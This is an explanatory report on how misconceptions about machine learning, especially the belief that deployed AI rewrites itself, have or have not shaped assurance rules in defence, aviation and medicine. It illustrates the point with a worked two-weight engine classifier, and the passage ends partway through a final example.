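# How mistaken pictures of machine learning have shaped AI assurance rules in defence, aviation and medicine

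## How a learned system works and what assurance rules ask of it

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes largely from numbers fitted to data. Its instructions are few and general, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote for each case. The methods for fitting the numbers are called machine learning. Developers in defence, aviation and medicine generally cannot put a learned system into service without first giving an authority grounds for confidence that it is acceptably safe and does its job. The activities and evidence meant to provide those grounds are called assurance.

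Four authorities write most of the rules this report covers. The US Department of Defense buys and operates its own weapons and software, so it sets the policy for testing them and decides when to field them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft and their equipment in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same for the European Union. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that counts as a device.

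Every assurance rule assumes some picture of how the software works, meaning a simplified account that is either stated in a document or implied by its requirements. An inspector who believes a system alters itself every night will ask for different evidence from one who believes it never changes. Checking either belief takes some knowledge of the mechanism, and a very small example is enough to show most of it.

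### A classifier with two weights

Suppose an airline wants software that flags aircraft engines for inspection. Each engine supplies two readings, both scaled to run from 0 to 5: its vibration and its power setting. Strong vibration suggests a worn bearing. But any engine shakes more at high power, so power ought to count against a flag. The program computes

score = (first weight × vibration) + (second weight × power)

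and flags the engine if the score is above 1. The weights are the fitted numbers. A programmer could pick them by hand; in machine learning a training procedure sets them, using records of past engines for which mechanics have noted the right answer.

Suppose the weights start at 0.6 and −0.6. The first record is of an engine with vibration 2 and power 1, in which mechanics found a worn bearing. Its score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, below the threshold, so the program misses the fault. The training procedure then corrects the weights, for example with the perceptron rule, one of the oldest methods. After a missed fault, the rule adds to each weight a small fraction of the reading it multiplies. After a false alarm it subtracts the same amount, and after a right answer it changes nothing. With a fraction of one tenth, the first weight rises by 0.2 to 0.8, and the second rises by 0.1 to −0.5.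 The same engine now scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, and the program flags it.

That is one training step, and a real training run repeats something like it over a great many records. *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (Buchanan and Miller, 2017) explains the general scheme for lay readers. A "cost function" measures how far the model is from perfect performance, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make that error as small as it can. The paper uses a common comparison with a box that has thousands of adjustable knobs, as well as the usual shorthand that engineers program computers "to teach themselves from data". In the engine example, the teaching consisted of two multiplications and two additions, carried out by a procedure that somebody wrote.

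Suppose the developers now stop training, fix the weights at 0.8 and −0.5, and install the program. Running the model on an input without changing its weights is called inference. An engine with vibration 3 and power 2 scores 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, and the program flags it. Another with vibration 2 and power 2 scores 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 and passes. Neither calculation changes the weights, so an engine with readings of 3 and 2 will still score 1.4 after the program has checked a thousand others.

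The program code, which multiplies, adds and compares with 1, is the same before and after training. The version that missed the worn bearing and the version that caught it differ only in two stored numbers. A separate program does the training. Its code also stays the same, and the airline need not install it on the aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 makes the same distinction between a model produced by machine learning, which it calls "just a mathematical function", and the model's implementation in hardware and software, which it calls "entirely traditional".

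The small example has only two weights, so an engineer can see at a glance that vibration counts towards a flag and power against it. A neural network chains together many such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear operation between one layer of sums and the next, and nobody can read its behaviour off the numbers in that way. Hand-written rules are easier to understand, as in Buchanan and Miller's example of a spam filter that blocks every email whose subject contains "cheap imported drugs". But a spammer can get past that rule by writing "discounted" instead of "cheap".

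### Four things that can change

Once the engine classifier is in service, its answers can become different, or worse, for four separate reasons.

Changing the system's code can change its output even if the weights stay the same. For example, if a programmer rewrites the routine that converts the raw sensor signal to the 0-to-5 scale, every score shifts.

Running the training procedure again on newer records can change the weights. Suppose the new weights are 0.7 and −0.4. The engine with readings of 2 and 1, which used to score 1.1, now scores exactly 1.0 and is no longer flagged.

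The input and its context change every time the program runs. The engine classifier's input is two numbers. A large language model's input includes the user's question, the earlier conversation and any documents that other software has fetched, so its behaviour can vary greatly while its weights stay the same. One name for this is in-context learning.

The conditions that produce the inputs can also change. If the airline fits a new engine mount that makes healthy engines vibrate more, readings of 3 and 2 still score 1.4 and produce a flag, but they no longer indicate a worn bearing. The output is now wrong even though the code and weights haven't changed. A difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use is called dataset shift.

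The standard vocabulary sorts itself out once each term has its place among these changes.

| Term | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | During development |
| Inference | The input; the weights stay as they are | Each time the model runs |
| Online learning | The weights | While the system is in operational use |
| Retraining | The weights, which developers release as a new version | Away from operational use |
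| Frozen model | Not the weights; the input, the world and the surrounding code still can | After release |

Regulators make much the same distinctions in different words. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses "offline learning" when the model is frozen at the end of development, and "online learning" when data acquired in operation continuously update its parameters. The FAA separates "learned AI", which is static in the operating environment, from "learning AI", which is dynamic there. It avoided the terms off-line and on-line because readers might confuse them with internet connection. The worry is reasonable, because a frozen model can run on a website's server and a device with no network connection can adjust its own weights.

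Of these, retraining is the easiest to mistake for learning in service. Suppose the airline collects a year of readings, trains on them at its headquarters and sends out version 2. The weights on each aircraft stayed fixed between releases, and the developers could test the new weights on a bench before any aircraft used them. The FAA therefore treats this as learned AI and puts each new version through safety assurance.

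Online learning would run the correction step on the aircraft after each inspection result, using the same arithmetic as in the worked example. Two aircraft with different histories would soon have different weights, and nobody would have tested either set. The FAA concludes that an assessor cannot qualify each version of such a system, so assurance would have to cover the learning process. It gave that problem a lower priority, and in 2024 it expected work on it to stay at an early research stage for more than three years.

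### What assurance asks for

The FAA defines safety assurance as all the activities and artifacts that "provide sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". Under this definition, someone has to write down a justification that others can examine, and some risk can remain as long as it is acceptable. The FAA makes the system's designer and developer responsible for that justification, and it advises against describing AI in human terms partly because doing so obscures who is responsible.

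Much of the work is verification or validation, which outsiders often confuse. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it meets the need it was built for. Suppose the specification for the engine classifier requires it to flag at least 95 of every 100 worn bearings in a set of test records. Running the test and counting the flagged bearings is verification. But the airline wanted fewer engines to fail in flight. If the dangerous bearings crack without vibrating until the last few minutes, the classifier can pass every test in its specification and still be nearly useless, and it takes validation to find that out.

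In machine learning, "validation" has another meaning. Developers usually train several candidate models (the airline might try correction fractions of one tenth and one twentieth) and compare them on a separate batch of records, which they call the validation set. The FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), asks them not to use the word this way in their submissions. It keeps "validation" for the meaning then in US device regulations, which is objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use "can be consistently fulfilled". The FDA's glossary of AI terms calls the developers' comparison "tuning", and adds that the test data should be independent of the data for training and tuning. Independence matters because a model chosen for its results on certain records will tend to look better on those records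 than on new ones. In aviation, by contrast, EASA's glossary lists "training, validation and test data sets" among the data of the development phase, so a reader moving between the two fields has to check which meaning is intended.

A deeper difficulty is linking requirements to design. Conventional aviation assurance works down from requirements for the aircraft to requirements for each system and each item within it, then back up through tests at each level. At every step down, the designer explains how the lower requirement serves the higher one. An engineer can do this for a hand-written rule, such as "flag any engine with vibration above 3 at power below 2", but can explain a learned weight of 0.8 only by the starting value, the records and the size of the correction. The FAA says that with a learned implementation "those links are broken". It expects existing regulations, which require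 that equipment perform its intended function and that designers mitigate failures, to remain adequate for learned systems. But it considers the existing guidance on how to show compliance for software and complex hardware inadequate.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a body of evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. Much of the effort shifts to checking whether the training records are correct and representative, and whether the model performs well enough on operational data not used in its development. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained that this is because a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

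### Three moments of control

An authority can usually act on this evidence before a system enters use, when its developer wants to change it, and while it is in service. The four kinds of change are unevenly distributed across these three stages.

Approval before use has to cover every input the system will meet. Developers therefore declare an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. EASA wants the range of each operating parameter and the distribution of values within it. Declaring vibration from 0 to 5 for the engine classifier would not be enough if nearly all the training records lay between 1 and 2. More evidence is required when a failure could do more harm. Aviation sorts components into five assurance levels on that basis, and in its 2024 paper EASA said that it would at first accept no machine-learning component at the two most demanding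 levels for airborne equipment. An FDA review before marketing covers the intended use, the data, the performance tests and the manufacturer's plans for keeping the device safe afterwards.

Change approval applies to new weights as well as new code, provided that someone releases them as a version. US device rules have long required manufacturers to validate or verify design changes, and to approve them internally, before implementing them. Some changes also go back to the regulator. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that algorithm changes beyond the original authorisation would likely need further review before marketing. It has since opened another route, described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer describes intended changes in its first submission and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can make them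 without a new submission. Either way, the process slows updates, and the FAA notes that having to assure each update limits how often a developer can issue one.

The conditions in which a system operates can also change. When the airline fits new engine mounts, nobody releases a new version of the classifier, so no change comes up for approval. Of the three controls, only monitoring in use is likely to catch the problem. The FAA assigns this monitoring to the continued-safety programme that already covers every certified aircraft. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance, drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The terms for generative AI in medical devices are still undecided, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on monitoring after sale as well as evaluation before it.

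Monitoring can also take longer to reveal missed faults than false alarms. Mechanics open every engine that the classifier flags, so a run of false alarms shows up within weeks. They have no such reason to open the engines that it passes, so a faulty bearing that it missed may not be found until the next scheduled overhaul, or until the bearing fails.

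## How to tell whether a mistaken picture shaped a rule

A mistaken picture is an account of how a learned system works that is wrong on a point that matters to the rule based on it. Suppose a rule assumes that the engine classifier adjusts its weights after every inspection. The weights are actually fixed, and the mistake matters because it affects what an airline has to test and how often. If the rule merely called the weights "settings", an engineer might object to the word, but the tests would stay the same.

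Most mistaken pictures contain some truth. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes folk theories, the informal explanations people use to make sense of a technology and decide what to do about it. These theories typically start from a real feature, such as a language model's training to predict the next piece of text, and go wrong when people mistake that feature for the whole system.

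### What does not count

A deliberate simplification leaves out detail that its author knows about and the rule does not need. The FAA's phrase "just a mathematical function" omits nearly everything about a neural network. But the same roadmap explains that a learned implementation breaks the usual links between requirements and design, so the phrase evidently did not mislead the FAA. A reader can check whether a simplification is of this kind by restoring the missing detail and seeing whether the requirement would change.

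A legal category determines which products a rule applies to. For example, the FDA's 2019 term "locked algorithm" covers an algorithm that gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. The agency chose this definition, so it cannot be false, although it may group products awkwardly. In a 2023 review, LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas similarly holds that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for a comparison such as AI as "the new electricity", but a description of how a system works can be false, because an engineer can check, for instance, whether the system's weights change in use.

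It is fairer to compare a document with the technology of its own date, because some descriptions were accurate when written and have since gone out of date. According to Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, when the European Commission began work on its 2020 white paper on AI, policymakers mostly had in mind systems for facial recognition, targeted advertising and automated decisions about people. ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, did not fit the categories in the draft AI Act that followed the white paper. The draft needed revision, but the people who wrote it had not misunderstood the systems that existed at the time.

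### A three-part test

Finding a mistaken picture in a document does not show that it affected the requirements. An introduction may contain a loose description of AI that nobody used when drafting the rest. A claim of influence should meet three conditions:

1. Presence: the picture appears in the document, or a requirement presupposes it.
2. Dependence: the requirement makes sense only if the picture is true.
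3. No equal rival: no other explanation accounts for the requirement as well.

Suppose a regulator tells airlines to rerun the original acceptance test every month on each installed engine classifier because, it says, AI keeps learning. The mistaken picture is clearly present, and the rule seems to depend on it, since a program with fixed weights will give the same scores on the same records every time. But a damaged memory chip could alter a stored weight, and a monthly test might catch that. If the regulator already requires monthly self-tests of all flight electronics, the rule has an ordinary explanation and the claim that the picture shaped it fails. The claim is much stronger if the classifier is the only equipment that needs the test.

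A drafting record can add useful evidence, as it does for Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) reconstructs the law's passage from hearings, amendments and votes. Supporters called the software a "black box", and the bill's sponsor said there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". The law opened all documents about the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

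The black-box picture is present, whether or not it was accurate. But the rule does not depend on it, because a vendor can keep even a simple points table secret, and opening the documents would help in that case too. Bargaining and commercial interest also explain the wording better than any belief about software does. The original bill required proof that the tools were free from bias, and its supporters settled for transparency when opponents disputed that there was any bias. One strong supporter was the head of the American Bail Coalition, and risk assessment threatened to replace the existing bail system.

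Boine makes a more ambitious claim about the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Boine traces this threshold to a belief in scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computation. The threshold does assume that capability rises at least roughly with computation. But legislators might also have chosen it because developers can count operations before anyone has evidence of harm, and Boine reports that the negotiators were short of both time and evidence. The essay relies on the timing and on who advised the negotiators. It has no drafting records showing why they agreed, so the influence is plausible but unproven. Boine also objects that the threshold misses companion chatbots, which can harm teenagers despite being trained with little computation,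 but it would miss them even if the scaling laws were exactly right.

The test is strict, so it will reject some genuine cases. A mistaken picture may have strengthened support for a requirement that existing law would have produced anyway. Evidence of this can sometimes be found in successive drafts, minutes and public comments, but not in the final text.

### Rival explanations

Existing law on product changes is often the simplest alternative explanation for a rule. A regulator who applies the long-standing US rules on device design changes to new weights need not hold any particular view of machine learning. Black and Murray (2019) write in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* that new regulatory regimes rarely arrive on "a blank canvas". The LawAI review adds that extending an existing law by analogy is often easier and cheaper than writing a new one. It helps to check whether the same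 requirement applies to a changed product with no learned component.

Inherited software standards can produce a similar effect. Committees reuse text, so a requirement that suits hand-written code may end up in guidance for learned systems because nobody had a replacement ready. If the wording is older than the use of machine learning in the field, no belief about machine learning can have produced it. Such a belief might still explain why a later committee expected the old wording to work, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

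A rule made from caution under uncertainty can look like one based on a false belief. A regulator who does not know whether a model will change in service may forbid changes, and so may one who wrongly believes that it will. Black and Murray observe that regulators usually demand approval in advance where the possible harm is a matter of "deep regret", such as a threat to life. Aviation and medicine both fit that description. Boine cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it has matured and become hard to change. One sign of caution is a built-in way to relax the rule as evidence accumulates, as in EASA's initial exclusion of machine learning from the two most demanding airborne levels.

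Companies may also lobby for a requirement because they can meet it cheaply or because it leaves their main business alone. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. IBM's witness asked for rules on specific uses of AI rather than on "the technology itself". Leach also found that senators repeated industry claims without their qualifications. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described curing cancer as a hope and said current systems could not yet do it. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

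These misunderstandings are about AI's benefits, so they are weak evidence of mistaken beliefs about how AI works. Leach is also openly critical of the industry, and writes that AI models "copy" instead of learning, which is close to a misconception on Lin's list. Still, the hearings show how a legislator can take up a witness's claim without its caveats. Lobbying and a mistaken picture can therefore both shape the same rule, since a lobbyist may supply the picture.

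### How lay were the authors?

Engineers wrote many assurance documents, so mistaken pictures in them are hard to blame on officials who know little about computers. The FAA's roadmap and EASA's concept paper both separate training from operation with some care.

Experts can also have a mistaken picture of machine learning. Lin uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, not the speaker's level of knowledge, and argues that researchers, policymakers and lay users can all hold informal and technical accounts at the same time. An engineer who has certified flight software for twenty years may know exactly how a neural network works and still choose tests designed for branching code. Habit and inherited standards probably explain that choice better than ignorance does, but a reader can seldom tell from a document alone which was the cause.

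Readers of a rule can also have a mistaken picture that its writers did not share. Officers have misread the US policy on autonomous weapons, for example, so readers can misapply a rule even when its text is sound.

### What studies of policymakers have found

Krafft, Young and colleagues' *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) is the best-known comparison of experts' and policymakers' ideas about AI. They surveyed two groups of AI researchers, with 98 and 86 people, and analysed 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. They sorted definitions of AI into two broad types. "Human" definitions compare a system with human thought or behaviour, while "ideal" ones describe it as reasoning correctly or achieving specified goals.

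| Measure | Researchers | Policy documents |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis of written definitions | 72% ideal (18 people wrote one) | 57% human |
| Definitions containing the word "human" | 28% | 62% |
| Gave no definition | Writing one was optional | 15 of 40 documents |

Eighteen definitions are very few, but the second survey gave a similar result. Krafft and colleagues asked those researchers to choose among four sample definitions, and 65% preferred an ideal one.

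In the first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI, but earlier research on city technology policy had found that government employees did not class them that way. Staff who do not recognise such a system as AI could fail to apply a rule about AI to it.

The study is much weaker evidence about mistaken pictures of how systems work. Krafft and colleagues found policymakers harder to reach, so they used policy documents as a proxy, and these came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments. The division into "human" and "ideal" definitions also doesn't sort them by how a system works. One "human" definition describes AI as making computers do things that require intelligence when humans do them, which fits frozen weights, online learning or hand-written rules. Google's definition, which the study classes as "ideal", describes programming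 that "learns and adapts", and a reader could easily take it to mean software that changes in service.

Metaphors are also limited evidence that a mistaken picture shaped a rule. The LawAI review lists 55 analogies for AI, but groups only nine of them under how AI operates. The others concern what AI is, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what effects it has. The review also describes a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than those who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups supported such policies. A regulator who thinks of AI as a "product" may likewise lean towards product-safety law but still choose another approach.

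Surveys of officials have mostly covered AI's effects and policy. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, collected 1,028 responses from elected local officials in 2022 and 2023. Just over half said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. That measures confidence, and a confident official can still be wrong about how a model works. Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to complete a survey in December 2021 and received responses from 129 offices, a rate of about 2%. The questionnaire defined AI as systems doing tasks that "usually require human intelligence" before the question about how much respondents had heard about it, so the answers cannot show how legislators would have described AI unprompted.

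More recent work also gives little direct evidence of how rule-makers picture machine learning. A survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, described in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), found that 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025, but people can use a chatbot without knowing anything about its weights. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by US state committees and acknowledged that, without interviews, policymakers' personal views "remain unknown". Lin looked for misconceptions in academic publishers' AI policies and found a "lookup-table picture" behind warnings that language models may reproduce existing text. Lin accepts that models sometimes do this, so the warnings are true as written, and Lin inferred the picture from their emphasis.

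None of these studies surveyed the staff who write assurance rules at the FDA, the FAA, EASA or the US Department of Defense about how they think a learned system works, and no published study appears to have done so. Such a survey would be feasible. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans, and a much smaller survey could test whether regulators think a deployed model's weights change when someone uses it. For now, anyone who wants to know what the rule writers believed has to infer it from what they published.

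## Software that rewrites itself in use

Most learned systems do not alter themselves as they work, because their weights stay fixed between releases. Yet people often picture AI as software that keeps changing in use, so that the system in service is no longer the one an authority tested. If that were generally true, test results would soon go out of date, and a regulator would have good reason to demand constant retesting or to keep such systems out of service. This picture also combines several kinds of change that an assessor has to treat differently.

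### What self-modifying code is

Self-modifying code changes its own instructions during execution, according to Ruppert in *Secure Coding*. In the engine classifier, the instructions are the steps that multiply, add and compare with 1. The classifier would be self-modifying if a programmer made it more cautious by having it overwrite its "compare with 1" step with "compare with 0.8" once it had flagged ten engines. The programmer could get the same effect without changing any instructions by storing the threshold as a number and having the program lower it.

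Ward's *Self-modifying code, Function pointers & {Safety, Security}* describes old mainframe programs that modified their own instructions to save memory and time. One of Ward's counts lists 76 modified branch instructions (which tell the computer where to go next), 107 modified length fields and 90 modified displacements (parts of memory addresses), all small edits to existing instructions. In all the production code of this type that the company had processed, Ward could recall only two cases of a program writing a whole block of instructions to memory and then running it.

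None of this involves learning. Online learning does not require self-modifying code either. In the engine example, the correction step changes two stored numbers but not the instructions. Retraining and automatic updating are distinct from both self-modifying code and online learning.

| Kind of change | What changes | What starts it | What testers can examine beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying code | The program's instructions | The running program | The original code, and any altered forms they can predict |
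| Online learning | The weights | The system in service, using new data | The learning procedure, but not each later set of weights |
| Retraining | The weights, as a new version | The developer | The new weights |
| Automatic updating | Code, weights or both | The device, which installs a version that the developer released | The new version |

Automatic updates probably do a lot to sustain the belief that software rewrites itself in use. A program that behaves differently after an overnight update seems to have changed itself, although its developer wrote the new version and the device only downloaded it. If a supplier retrained the engine classifier every week and sent out the new weights automatically, an airline might find it hard to distinguish the result from online learning. But every aircraft would have the same weights, and the supplier could have tested them first.

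### Bans in military safety guidance

Several official documents ban self-modifying code in nearly the same words. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) tells designers to prevent unauthorised or accidental changes to software, and adds: "This includes preventing self-modification of the code." NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) has the same rule under the same heading, "Unauthorized Access". An FAA (2020) advisory circular on computer systems for commercial space launches puts it under "Security". The circular lists the 1999 edition of the US handbook among its references, so the FAA probably took the wording from there or from a related text.

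The surrounding rules show that the ban is meant to prevent direct or accidental changes to the finished program. NATO wants the core safety program in read-only or protected memory, where the rest of the system cannot overwrite it, and prefers processors that keep instructions and data in separate memories. It forbids patches, meaning direct edits to the finished program, and requires developers to make each change in the source code and recompile it. It also requires periodic checksums, which are numbers computed from the contents of memory that will almost certainly differ if the contents have changed. NASA similarly requires safety-critical software to detect accidental changes to memory and recover to a known safe state.

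The US handbook gives the reasoning behind such rules. Testing a program adds to confidence in a fielded system only if that system contains the program that engineers tested, and the handbook mentions cases where the wrong version of a component entered service and caused unexpected failures. A program that can alter itself creates the same problem without anyone installing the wrong version. People also find such code hard to follow. Ruppert warns that it is harder to predict, read and maintain, and MITRE's *Excessive Use of Self-Modifying Code* classes it as a maintainability problem.

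The bans concern memory and code, and they would make equal sense for a missile controller with no learned component. They therefore fail the first condition, which is that a mistaken picture of AI be present in the rule. If there is any influence, it may run from the bans to beliefs about AI, since someone who already believes that AI rewrites itself could read a ban and conclude that military guidance forbids AI.

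The frozen engine classifier complies with the ban on self-modifying code. Even online learning falls outside the ban's literal wording, which covers source, assembly and object code, because weights are data. A system could therefore change its behaviour a great deal in service without breaking this rule, though it would probably break others. For example, NATO requires the operating system to protect the integrity of data as well as programs. If the engineers had included the weights in the periodic checksum, a single learning step would make the check fail, just as memory corruption would.

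The ban might affect learned systems in one case, for reasons unrelated to learning. Some libraries for running neural networks generate machine instructions while the program is running, to suit the chip it runs on. This is close to the practice that Ward had seen only twice. An assessor could reasonably object to it in a weapon, and the developer could answer the objection by generating the instructions beforehand and storing them.

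The bans are also not absolute. Under the US handbook, if a design does not fully comply with one of these general requirements, a safety analyst must assess and record the resulting risk. NATO describes its publication as a reference document, not a compliance document. Both remain in use. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) refers programmes to the handbook, and the 2016 text was still NATO's current edition in February 2026.

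IEC 61508-3 is the software part of the main international standard for electronic safety systems. A table of design techniques in its 2010 edition lists AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration as not recommended at the top three of its four safety levels. AI fault correction means using an AI program to predict faults and correct them while the system runs, and the standard describes it in terms of rules derived from the specification. Dynamic reconfiguration moves a system's functions onto whatever hardware still works after a failure.

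That entry is hard to read as advice against neural networks in general. The engine classifier checks for worn bearings and does not correct faults in its own computer. Caution is also a reasonable explanation for the entry, because a system that repairs itself in an unplanned way may end up in a condition that nobody has analysed. Still, the table lists AI beside a technique for changing a system while it runs, and a reader who knew AI only from this table could easily misunderstand it.

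### A flight control network that did learn

The picture of software that rewrites itself in use has some basis in fact. In the 2000s NASA tested a neural network in the flight control system of a modified F-15 fighter, and the network's weights changed during flight. The control system compared the aircraft's response with that of an aircraft that handled well, adjusted the weights to reduce the difference, and added the network's output to the ordinary control commands as a correction. NASA hoped that a damaged aircraft could recover some of its normal handling, even if no engineer had foreseen the damage.

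To test this, the engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail, and had pilots fly in formation with the learning switched on and off. They reported in 2007 that the aircraft generally responded better in pitch with learning on. But it also tended to rock from side to side as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements amplified each other.

The software had to learn in flight to help a crew with a jammed tail surface, so nobody could test the resulting weights before the aircraft flew with them. In the mistaken picture, all AI works this way. The F-15's software learned in flight because a team had designed a learning procedure, connected it to the controls and switched it on. Anyone assessing the aircraft could have found the procedure in the design documents.

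Control engineers call a system of this kind adaptive because its parameters change during operation. In later documents, it is not always clear whether "adaptive" means that a system changes in use or only that developers fitted it to data.

### A test manual for systems that "learn and change"

The most important example is the US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which sets out how the military should test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. It applies to "machine learning, neural networks, and other forms of adaptive algorithms" that enable autonomous decisions. If "adaptive" means what it did for the F-15, or what the FDA meant by it in 2019, this wording classes every neural network as a system that changes in use. The manual's long glossary defines "hallucination" and "fuzz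 testing" but not "adaptive".

A later requirement goes further and says testers must characterise unexpected behaviour and the results of certain tests as the system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to data. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, like the engine records, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI. Most supervised models stop learning before they are fielded, so the requirement does not describe a typical learned system in the manual's scope.

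Other passages in the manual get this right. They tell testers to use the test data once "intended learning is complete", and then to check how the trained model behaves in its operational setting. If the model falls short, the developers can repeat the training until it performs as required. Testers must also state in their plans "when, how, and how often models are trained", including whether any training happens during test events. This is the right thing to find out, because it distinguishes a frozen classifier from something like the F-15 network.

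The manual therefore contains the mistaken picture, in two phrases, alongside a more accurate one. The second condition, dependence, is harder to meet, because the requirement with the doubtful wording would still have a purpose without the words "learns and changes". It covers characterising emergent behaviour, which the glossary defines as unexpected patterns arising from the interaction of simple components, and characterising the results of negative tests, which feed a system invalid or unexpected inputs. Both are worth doing on a frozen model. For example, if the engine classifier's vibration sensor fails and reads zero, the score can never rise above 1, so the classifier will pass every engine. A negative test would reveal this fault on the first day, even though the fault does not involve learning.

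The phrase "learns and changes" could also plausibly be loose shorthand for changes over a system's life. The manual covers that whole life, including the years after fielding, when developers may retrain the model. It lists "intentional model updates" and model drift among the causes of changed performance. Its examples of "system evolution" are new sensors, new data and new data feeds, all of which people install. On this evidence, the claim that a mistaken picture shaped the requirement is weak.

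Loose wording can still lead testers to waste effort. Suppose a programme has 60 flights in which to test a frozen model that recognises vehicles from a drone. A test officer takes the manual literally and sets aside 20 of them to repeat earlier scenes at the end of the exercise, to find out what the model has learned. The weights are the same as on the first day, so any difference in the results must come from the light, the weather, the sensor or some other part of the system. Comparing checksums of the stored weights would have shown in minutes that they had not changed, and the officer could have flown the 20 flights over unfamiliar terrain. This example is hypothetical, but flights on a test range are expensive enough for such waste to matter.

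The opposite error may be more dangerous. A commander who believes that the system learns in use may excuse a poor test result, expecting the system to improve with experience. But a frozen model that mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a missile launcher will keep making that mistake until someone retrains it.

Repeat tests do have a use when a system stores information about past events. NATO's guidance describes programs whose behaviour may depend on events "arbitrarily far in the past", and it recommends testing them with different histories of inputs. A drone that stores where it last saw a vehicle may respond differently to the same scene, even though its weights haven't changed. The manual's phrase is partly right about such a system, which does change its behaviour according to the data it has received. But testers should look for the effects of stored history by varying the order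 of events, which is a better test than flying the same scenes a fortnight later.

### "Evolution" in the UN weapons talks

The idea that software rewrites itself in use also appears in a definition proposed at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. States hold these talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2018 China submitted a paper listing five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, the absence of human control throughout a task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once started, indiscriminate effects, and evolution. By evolution China meant that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

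Software that rewrites itself would go well beyond ordinary online learning. The F-15 network changed its weights in flight, but it only produced corrections to control commands, and changing the weights could not have given it a new function.

A definition that requires evolution would leave out weapons that are already possible. For example, a munition could circle over an area, pick out a vehicle with a frozen image classifier and attack it without human approval. It would be lethal and choose its own target, but it would not learn during use. A ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics would not cover it. The test in US policy is whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, so it makes no difference whether the weapon learns.

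The mistaken picture is easy to find in China's paper, but its influence is much harder to establish. A government might make evolution a defining characteristic because it expected autonomous weapons to learn in the field, but it might just as easily do so to support a ban without giving up any weapon it planned to build.

The rest of the list favours the second explanation, that China wanted to keep the forbidden class small. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so that characteristic alone excludes nearly everything, and it has nothing to do with learning. The definition would have been almost as narrow without evolution. In 2022 China proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, and it kept evolution among the characteristics of the unacceptable kind. That is consistent with both a sincere fear of self-improving weapons and a wish to keep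 the forbidden class small.

### "Learned" and "learning" AI in aviation

The FAA's 2024 roadmap avoids these difficulties by distinguishing learned AI, which is "under the direct control of the designer", from learning AI, which adapts in the operational environment. According to a footnote, practitioners have not agreed on terms for the two, so the FAA chose a pair that marks what it calls a critical characteristic for safety.

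The designer controls when the weights change and whether anyone tests them before an aircraft uses them. This counts as "direct control" even though no designer chose the value 0.8 for the weight on vibration. An assessor needs to know both things, and can learn them from this distinction without judging how "intelligent" the system is.

The FAA also says that learning AI needs separate treatment because it may get worse as it adapts, by picking up "anomalous, ungeneralizable, or inaccurate information". The engine classifier shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose it runs the correction step on the aircraft, starting from weights of 0.8 and −0.5. It flags an engine with vibration 3 and power 2, and mechanics find nothing wrong. The rule subtracts one tenth of each reading from the corresponding weight, which leaves 0.5 and −0.7.

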